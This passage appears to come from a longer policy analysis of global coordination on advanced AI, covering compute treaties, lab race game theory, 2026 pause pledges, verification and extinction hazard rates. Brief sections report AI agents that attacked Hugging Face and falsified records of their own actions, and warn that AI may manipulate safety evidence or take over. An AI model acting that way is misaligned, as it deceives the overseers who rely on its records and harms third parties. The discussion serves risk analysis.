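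Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* uses theories of international relations to argue that humanity will probably unite under a world system of governance if it does not go extinct first. Both forecasts concern the long run, and a world order that arrived in 300 years would come too late to affect how people build advanced AI in this century.

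### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Strong global control would matter most if some future invention were too dangerous for a divided world. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

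Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

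His best-known example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people. A black ball could also make normal governments more likely to attack, for instance by giving a huge advantage to whichever side attacked first. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might do this.

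Millions of small decisions could also add up to a disaster. Bostrom guesses that half the world might do something collectively ruinous for a private gain of less than 1 per cent of income. Gradual disempowerment could follow this pattern, although it is not his example. Each firm that replaces its staff with AI benefits and barely reduces human control of the economy, but together these firms might end that control.

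Bostrom argues that protecting against every kind of black ball would require extremely effective policing within states and a way to settle the most dangerous conflicts between them. He imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, while AI monitors the feeds for signs of an attack. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

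Yet even this argument does not require a superorganism. The global institutions would have to deal reliably with problems that could devastate civilisation, but they would not have to make states cooperate on anything else. Bostrom notes that, in theory, one superpower would be enough if it could impose a solution on everyone in an emergency.

The hypothesis also concerns events much milder than extinction. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. Billions of people could survive such an event. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making such scenarios more likely and warns against relying too much on governance.

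Bostrom's point about timing is harder to dismiss. Countries can take decades to negotiate an agreement and build the institutions to enforce it, whereas a dangerous invention might spread within months. Governments that wait for clear proof of danger may respond too late. Even though both superpowers accepted during the Cold War that nuclear war could destroy them, their arsenals still grew to a peak of about 70,000 warheads.

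### Controlling only the chokepoints

Nuclear weapons have stayed rare partly because few countries can make enriched uranium or plutonium. Advanced AI has similar chokepoints. A few factories make nearly all of the best AI chips, and training a leading model can take tens of thousands of them. Countries might therefore be able to prevent the most dangerous developments by controlling the chips and the largest training runs, while still competing over everything else.

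*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a treaty of this kind, led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations in total and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 for 16 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

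Somebody with a small unmonitored cluster could exceed these limits, but only slowly. If each chip does 5 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, 16 chips do 8 × 10^15. They would need about two weeks to reach the level that requires approval and about four years to reach the level that the treaty bans.

People could go on using existing AI, and the treaty would make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. States would keep their own laws, armies and disputes. This is far less unity than an ant colony has. It is also less than Assadi's strong coordination requires, because the treaty would only keep machines from becoming able to fill every role, and competition could still reward the use of machines. That would be enough to block the first premise of the either-or claim, that machines will become able to fill every role. Companies could still replace many workers with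 the AI they already had, so the treaty would do more to prevent a takeover than to save jobs.

These chokepoints will weaken as the technology spreads and becomes cheaper. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by between 3 and 60 times a year. If this reduction is *g* times a year, a model that now needs 10^26 calculations will fit under a limit of 10^24 after

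*t* = ln 100 / ln *g*

years. That is about four years if *g* is 3, and just over one year if *g* is 60. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to find and watch ever smaller groups of chips. Eventually a home computer might be enough, and Scher and colleagues think that monitoring those would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

They therefore want to restrict research on better methods as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. This agreement would go much further than a limit on chips, because it would bar some scientists from studying certain topics. It would also become less effective if AI systems learned to do the research themselves.

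Limits on training do not cover some sources of progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a finished model can become more capable if it runs for longer on each problem. Developers can also adapt a model, typically using less than 1 per cent of the computing that its original training took.

A dangerous model would be especially hard to contain once someone had trained it. Barnett says training might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running the model might take only a few. The leading models that anyone can download are about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett considers the spread of chips difficult to reverse and the creation of such a model almost impossible to reverse. He wants governments to start tracking chips now, before anyone has agreed to a halt.

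The figures for falling costs come from an industry that is free to test new ideas on enormous numbers of chips. A treaty would probably slow this progress, though nobody knows by how much. Controlling the chokepoints therefore seems likely to delay the danger, perhaps for years or decades, but not to remove it permanently. People could use that time to make AI safer, strengthen their defences or build trust between governments. If they did none of these things, they might eventually have to choose between very close surveillance and great danger. Premise 4 could thus be false today but closer to true later, although even close surveillance would not turn people into parts of a superorganism.

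### World tyranny and the dangers of division

Nobody could flee a tyrannical world government or compare it with a freer one, and the same is true of a global superorganism. Bostrom adds that no rival state could overtake such a government economically or intervene. Surveillance might then let the government suppress every challenge and last indefinitely.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that a global dictatorship could become more stable by stagnating. A dictatorship that bans new ideas normally falls behind its rivals, but a world state would have none, so its rulers could simply avoid all change. Even a well-meaning world government might slowly decay without competition, as old companies and legal systems often do.

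If one government commanded all the world's police and armies and relied on advanced AI to run them, a hostile system would need to capture only one institution. Trying to create a world government by force could also start the war it was supposed to prevent.

A divided world has its own dangers, including arms races, economic competition that nobody can stop, and the chance that one reckless country or company builds something that harms everyone. Tyranny is also possible in a divided world. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a treaty's powers to track chips and researchers, but reply that without a treaty, a private company might build an aligned superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This reply should appeal mainly to readers who think alignment is achievable soon, and Scher and colleagues do not think it is.

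The choice depends partly on how bad a lasting tyranny would be compared with extinction. Suppose a world government would lower the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 4 per cent but add a 10 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. If extinction counts as a loss of 1 and tyranny as a loss of *s*, the world government is worth having when

0.10 × *s* < 0.10 − 0.04

which means that *s* must be less than 0.6. Someone who cares only whether humans survive would set *s* at zero and accept the bargain. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction would refuse it.

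A narrow treaty might largely avoid this choice. Each country could check the others' chips with its own inspectors and keep its own army, so no single body would have to hold all the power. Assadi suggests that coordination among states may be a more promising goal than a world government. A country could leave a treaty that others abused, which it couldn't do under a world state. But it could also leave to build the AI that the treaty banned.

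## How well can companies and states coordinate over AI?

A treaty on AI chips would protect people only while its members kept to it, and each member might do better by cheating while the others complied. Governments and companies can fail to reach or keep an agreement even when all of them would gain from it. But they sometimes succeed, and those successes suggest what an agreement on AI would need.

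### Why agreements fail when everyone would gain

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why groups often fail to provide things that all their members want. Suppose ten AI companies could each spend $1 billion on safety research, and every $1 billion spent would prevent $3 billion of harm, spread evenly across the ten. If they all pay, each spends $1 billion and avoids $3 billion of harm. But a company gets only $300 million of the benefit from its own $1 billion, so it does better to pay nothing and enjoy what the others provide. If all ten reason this way, nobody pays. This is free riding. In general, a selfish member of a group of *n* will contribute only if

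*B* / *n* > *c*

where *c* is the cost of the contribution and *B* is its benefit to the whole group, even though the group gains whenever *B* is greater than *c*. Assadi notes that the same problem arises with asteroids, since a country that deflected one would protect every other country for nothing.

Olson expected small groups to coordinate better, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit. This is encouraging for AI, since only a handful of companies can train the leading models. But most people whom reckless AI might harm do not own AI companies, so even a dominant company would bear only a small part of the loss.

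The political scientist James Fearon studied a different kind of failure in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. Suppose again that country A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a territory from country B, but that each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the territory's value by fighting. War is then worth 50 per cent of the territory's value to A and 30 per cent to B, so any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 per cent leaves both better off.

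Private information can prevent such a deal. Suppose A may have a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent. If it has the weapon, it will refuse anything under 70 per cent. B can offer 70 per cent, which A will accept either way, and keep 30, or it can offer 50 per cent, which A will accept only if it has no secret weapon. With the lower offer, B keeps 50 per cent if A accepts but can expect only 10 per cent if A fights. If B thinks A probably doesn't have the weapon, the lower offer is better for B on average, but it sometimes leads to war. A can't prevent this by announcing that it has the weapon, because it would say the same if it were bluffing. A country that claims to be close to a breakthrough in AI has a similar problem, because proving the claim might reveal the breakthrough to its rivals.

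Fearon's other main obstacle is the commitment problem, in which a concession now makes a rival strong enough to demand more later. AI could make this severe, because a country that gained a huge lead might no longer need to keep its earlier promises. Companies' promises can be just as hard to rely on. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level AI first. But the charter doesn't name anyone outside the company to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious or how close it is.

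### The fishers of Alanya

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, collected cases in which people looked after a shared resource without a ruler. One example in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the fishery at Alanya, where about 100 people fished and sometimes fought over the best places. After about ten years of trial and error, they found a system that worked, in which boats took turns at those places.

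The fishers spaced the fishing places so that a net at one did not block the fish at the next. They drew lots each September, then moved their boats east until January and west until May, always towards the migrating fish.

Some invented figures show why this held. Suppose there are 50 boats and 50 places, of which five yield 200 kilograms of fish a day and the rest yield 40. By taking turns, each boat averages

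0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 40 = 56

kilograms a day. Racing for the good places would not increase the total catch, and would add fuel costs and fights. A fisher who took a good place out of turn could gain 160 kilograms that day, but the boat whose turn it was would arrive and find him there. Other fishers would take its side, because they would want the same help when their own turn came. The person with the most to lose from cheating was always there to see it, so policing cost almost nothing.

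Ostrom also described fishers elsewhere in Turkey, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, who did not solve similar problems. There were more of them than at Alanya, and they used different kinds of boats and gear, so rules that suited some hurt others.

### Ozone, bombs and germs

States have no authority above them to enforce agreements, but they have sometimes coordinated anyway. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and production of these gases has almost ended. A few companies made most CFCs and could sell substitutes instead. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change. The US government estimated that the country would gain far more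 than it spent even if it acted alone, mostly by preventing skin cancer, so it had less reason to free ride.

Cheating still occurred. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The scientists could detect the breach from abroad because the gas drifts across borders.

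The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has a more mixed record. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, yet only nine have them now. Countries without the weapons promised not to build them and to accept inspections, in return for help with nuclear power and the nuclear states' promise to pursue disarmament. Many also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty probably explains only part of the low number, since many countries may not have wanted the weapons anyway.

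The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it, and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Governments later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose companies' secrets.

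Where these agreements worked, others could usually detect a breach before it did much damage, and cheating brought extra fish or cheap refrigerant rather than power over everyone else. Members could also earn a living while keeping the rules. AI only partly fits this pattern. Large data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders cannot see whether the chips inside are running a chatbot or training its dangerous successor. A lab that gives up the most advanced AI has nothing equivalent to sell, and a successful cheat might get far enough ahead to ignore any punishment.

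### A race between two labs

A simple game shows how much these differences matter. Two labs each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, neither gains a lead and each gets 1. Racing may cause a catastrophe, which subtracts 20 from both labs' payoffs even if only one raced. Each lab's expected result is therefore its original payoff minus 20 times the probability of catastrophe.

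Suppose first that this probability is 5 per cent with one racer and 5.5 per cent with two, and then that it is 20 per cent with one and 22 per cent with two:

| What the labs do | Result when danger is low | Result when danger is high |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, −1 for the other | 1 for the racer, −4 for the other |
| Both race | −0.1 each | −3.4 each |

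When danger is low, a lab does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, the lab gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the rival races, the lab gets −0.1 by racing and −1 by pausing. Both labs therefore race, although both would be better off if both paused.

When danger is high, the best reply to a pause is to pause (a payoff of 3 rather than 1), but the best reply to racing is still to race (−3.4 rather than −4). A lab that pauses alone faces nearly all of the danger and gets none of the profit. In general, a lab gains by joining a race unless doing so adds more than 5 percentage points (1 ÷ 20) to the probability of catastrophe, however dangerous the race already is. When many labs are racing, each adds less danger, so each has even more reason to join.

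How much trust would two frightened labs need? If *t* is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is better when

3*t* − 4(1 − *t*) > *t* − 3.4(1 − *t*)

which means that *t* must be above about 23 per cent. That is not a great deal of trust, but it depends on both labs fearing the same thing. A lab that puts the danger at the low level will race whatever happens, and a rival that fears the high level but knows this will race too.

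Inspection can help even when neither lab is very afraid. Suppose danger is low and inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough that the other lab can resume work and both end up racing. The average payoff from cheating is then 4(1 − *d*) − 0.1*d*, which is less than the 3 from an honest pause once *d* is above about 24 per cent. A fine of more than 1 for racing would also work, because pausing would then be a lab's best choice at either level of danger, whatever its rival did. A shared belief in the danger makes a joint pause possible, but the labs still need some reason to expect each other to keep to it.

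### Promises and pauses in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise that it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

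Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if a rival was about to build an equally dangerous model without similar safeguards. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since admitting it could trigger a pause. They think it is better to be honest than to retain a promise nobody will follow, but worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

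In June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. This conditional offer matches the best reply in the high-danger game, which is to pause if the rival pauses and race if the rival does. But two labs that follow this policy can race indefinitely while each waits for the other to stop.

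*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. This could matter a good deal, because a lab that fears catastrophe will still race if it thinks its rivals don't share that fear. The statement did not ask anyone to pause, so it also avoided the weakness of a 2023 open letter that called on all labs to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed that letter, but as Felstead notes, no lab paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow.

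OpenAI did slow down alone after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August, according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit reports in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The game does not predict this, but it leaves out the damage an accident does to the company responsible, which may face investigations, lawsuits and lost customers. That damage gives a company a reason to repair its own failures, but little reason to stay behind its rivals afterwards.

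On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for every leading company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and for the United States to seek coordination with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right".

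Endorsements are easy to make, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* notes that the companies kept launching products in the first week of October. The launches are weak evidence of bad faith, since Amodei had not proposed stopping all releases and one of the new products was a smaller, cheaper Claude. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) names more basic obstacles to coordination, including profit, foreign competition and opposition from President Trump.

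By 30 November Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also barred new frontier models from research on their successors for 14 days, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, so the delay is better evidence of sincerity than a signature. However, UA.News's *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei described the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Google did not follow Anthropic, and Freedom Bunker counts four new frontier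 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

Amodei hopes that rivals will copy good practices anyway, in what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits which safety practice drew them to Anthropic and has them name it to the companies they turned down. He says other companies then take more interest in that practice. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which makes others race faster. He also argues that even Anthropic's own safety standards are far too low. The recruiting method might well spread cheap improvements, but a long pause would cost more than most companies would pay to attract staff.

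On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want to limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence and require developers to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals followed, which is Fearon's problem of private information.

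OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. But according to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that labs calculate perplexity differently. A limit would therefore mean little until the labs agreed on one test and let somebody else run it.

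### Would a joint pause be legal?

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bars competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output without asking whether it also did some good, and a joint pause is, on its face, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead points out that firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating would make a pause effective, but would also help a court conclude that the companies had formed an illegal agreement.

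Companies might not be able to defend a pause in court by arguing that it made people safer. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in a case about engineers who refused to bid against one another on price, and who claimed that competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but companies would have to spend years in court to find out. They could instead each sign a contract with the same independent auditor, who would decide when a model was too dangerous. Felstead considers this easier to defend but still risky. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

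A law requiring companies to pause would remove most of this difficulty, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also impose the fine that changes the payoffs in the race game. Amodei now wants Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to help develop the next one, and wants regulators to be able to block training or release.

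David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls this "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would write rules for their own benefit. He argues that large labs can absorb the costs but small developers can't. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam adds that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators honest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees that competition is producing bad results, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies, which partly answers Sacks, though much depends on which companies regulators classify as frontier. The rules may also partly serve the companies' interests without being harmful, just as rich countries' chemical companies could profit from CFC substitutes while the ozone layer recovered.

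The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September the leading labs signed a White House accord promising to police themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article from early December, found that no new laws and no real enforcement had followed Amodei's September essay.

### Washington and Beijing

An American law would not bind Chinese companies, and Trump has said that he does not want restrictions to leave the United States behind China. The two governments nevertheless agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them to "exchange views on risks and benefits" but don't limit what either country may build.

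Before a November summit in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods of testing advanced models before release. He also wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests and a direct channel could reduce the problem of private information, since each country would learn more about the other's accidents. They would do little to solve the problem of commitment, because neither country would give anything up.

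The Cold War offers some encouragement. Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963 and agreed on limits to their long-range missiles in 1972. But AI can change a lot in nine years, and those limits were easier to verify than limits on AI would be, because both countries could count missile silos from satellites. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that the government use the new talks to start preparing ways to verify an agreement. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports the idea. A pact that states only this principle would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, because nearly every country could sign it but there would be no way to check compliance.

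### AI as inspector, negotiator and cheat

AI itself might make it easier to check whether an agreement is being kept. Inspectors normally have to see a company's secrets, which it doesn't want its rivals to learn. Two rivals could jointly build an AI inspector and let it read all of a lab's training records. It would report only whether the lab had kept the agreement, and then be erased. Both rivals would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with it. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be people doing a similar job, and he compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks.

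AI may also help people find terms they can accept. In a 2024 experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, an AI wrote statements of common ground for small groups of British people who disagreed about politics. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The advantage was small, and the participants, unlike governments with military secrets, had little reason to bluff.

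Chip design could also make an agreement partly enforce itself. Suppose manufacturers built AI chips that stopped working unless they received a new permit every month, and each of two countries held half of the key for issuing permits. If one country caught the other cheating, it could withhold its half and stop the chips in both countries. Cheating would then lead to a joint pause instead of a race. But this would fail if a country could make enough chips of its own without the permit requirement, or learned to disable it.

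AI could also make cheating easier. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records of their own actions, and a company that uses AI to write and check its records might not notice if they were falsified. Anthropic warns in its scaling policy that AI systems doing much of the research behind a safety assessment may manipulate the evidence. Ya Libnan reports that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack would take too much computing to be practical, but permits or secret inspections that rely on encryption would be unreliable if AI could break it.

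The speed of AI progress may be the hardest problem. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If inspectors took six months to discover a breach, the cheat's systems could by then handle tasks about 2.8 times as long (2^1.5). If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, they could handle tasks 64 times as long (2^6), and the honest side might never catch up. Inspectors could also use AI to work faster, but they would still need permission to enter a building, and governments would still need time to decide how to respond.

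## How fast could this happen, and does "long run" make it inevitable?

The speed of AI development matters because governments that need ten years to reach an agreement can still control a danger that takes fifty years to develop. But some people expect extinction however slowly AI develops, because they think anything that can happen eventually will. Their argument depends on the yearly danger staying high.

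### Does a small yearly risk add up to certainty?

A hazard rate is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the rate is *h* every year, the chance of surviving *t* years is

*S* = (1 − *h*)^*t*

If *h* is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years and about a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. If the rate stays constant, extinction is inevitable in the long run.

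Now suppose the rate starts at 0.1 per cent a year but halves at the end of each century. The yearly rates add up to 0.1 over the first century, 0.05 over the second and 0.025 over the third, and the total never goes above 0.2. The chance of surviving for ever is then *e*^−0.2, or about 82 per cent.

The rate also has to fall quickly enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If it were 0.1 per cent in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of that in the third and so on, the sum of the rates would grow without limit. Extinction would still be certain eventually, although it might take an extremely long time.

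| Yearly hazard rate | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% in every century | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 0.1% divided by the number of the century | 75% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.1%, halving every century | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Nobody knows the true rate, which makes certainty even harder to justify. Suppose the annual rate never changes and is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or practically zero. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is then about 50 per cent, because it would almost certainly survive if the lower rate were the true one. Putting the average rate, 0.05 per cent, into the formula would wrongly give a chance of only 0.7 per cent.

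### What could lower the danger or keep it high?

Much of the danger from AI may come in the first decades of building it. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 per cent a year for 50 years and then drops to 0.001 per cent a year, because people have learned to align AI or have agreed to limit it. Humanity would have about a 61 per cent chance of surviving the first 50 years, and about a 55 per cent chance of surviving the following 10,000 years as well. Most of the risk would come in those 50 years, so what people did then would matter far more than how long the future lasted.

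People can also adapt to a danger. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying people to report security flaws, testing software automatically and fixing it faster. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to cause similar trouble, and want governments to strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. But a successful AI takeover might leave people unable to act on what they had learned.

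Other changes could keep the danger high. Cheaper computing would let more people build dangerous systems. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that AI will not be the last powerful digital technology that people can misuse, so governments may have to keep creating new controls. Most importantly, people who had lost control of their institutions would have little power to reduce the remaining danger, so the hazard rate could stay high, or rise, for as long as humans survived.

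Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Competition can put those who refuse at a severe disadvantage, as the spread of farming did. But this argument depends on incentives, which people can sometimes change, and a longer timespan does not make it stronger.

### What 200,000 years of survival can tell us

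*Homo sapiens* has survived asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases for at least 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to estimate how high the natural extinction risk could be. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 per year, humans would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting this long, so the risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the risk is probably lower than that too. Counting the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000.

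One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, its scientists will always find a long history behind them, even if most such species died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the natural risk were high, most species that survived to develop science would have done so unusually early, and so would have a short history. In their simplest model, this bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias could be much larger only if science were almost impossible to develop sooner, which they find implausible, since some people in Africa may have been making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago.

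Evidence from other mammals supports a similar conclusion. Fossil-based estimates of mammal extinction rates include 0.4 and 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which correspond to average species lifespans of about 2.5 million and 550,000 years. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. If natural causes were the only danger, humans could reasonably expect to last hundreds of thousands more years.

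These figures cover only dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller. Nobody in the past 200,000 years lived alongside advanced AI, so their survival is no evidence that people can. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make the same point about nuclear weapons. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year would still have been more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes.

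The natural extinction rate became a poor guide for other animals once humans became a new danger to them. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* calculates that, at the natural rate, about 9 of 29,400 vertebrate species would disappear between 1900 and 2050. About 543 have already disappeared, and the total would reach 1,058 if the species now closest to extinction were also gone by 2050. A long record of survival can therefore mislead after a more capable species spreads, but this doesn't tell us how likely AI is to have the same effect on people.

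The extinction of more than 99 per cent of all species that have ever lived doesn't show that human extinction is inevitable either. Unlike trilobites, humans can study the dangers they face and agree to act on them, although they may fail to act in time.

### How fast is AI improving?

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a time horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

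Estimates of the growth rate differ. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, but its January 2026 results showed a doubling every 89 days for models released since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post forecasts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, because developers will no longer be able to increase their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

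If a time horizon of *a* hours doubles every *d* months, it will reach *b* hours after

*t* = *d* × log₂(*b* / *a*)

months. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. That is 28 months if the time horizon doubles every four months, and about four years if it doubles every seven. Counting from spring 2026, AI would be able to do a year's work on such tasks by 2028 or 2030.

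The measure has serious limits, however. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that the best models can already do nearly all the tasks in its expanded test, so the test needs longer tasks. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the results now depend more on how researchers analyse the data, and correcting one mistake lowered recent figures by up to 20 per cent. With a four-month doubling time, a 20 per cent reduction would push the forecast date back by only about six weeks, while a change in the doubling time would matter much more.

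The tasks are also mostly software problems with clear answers, and a system that fails half the time needs supervision. Longer projects are even harder to score. In May 2026, after Google claimed that its agents had built an operating system for about $900, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, accepted that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. But it argued that ordinary benchmarks can't measure such work, and criticised Google for not releasing the code or the thousands of lines of instructions.

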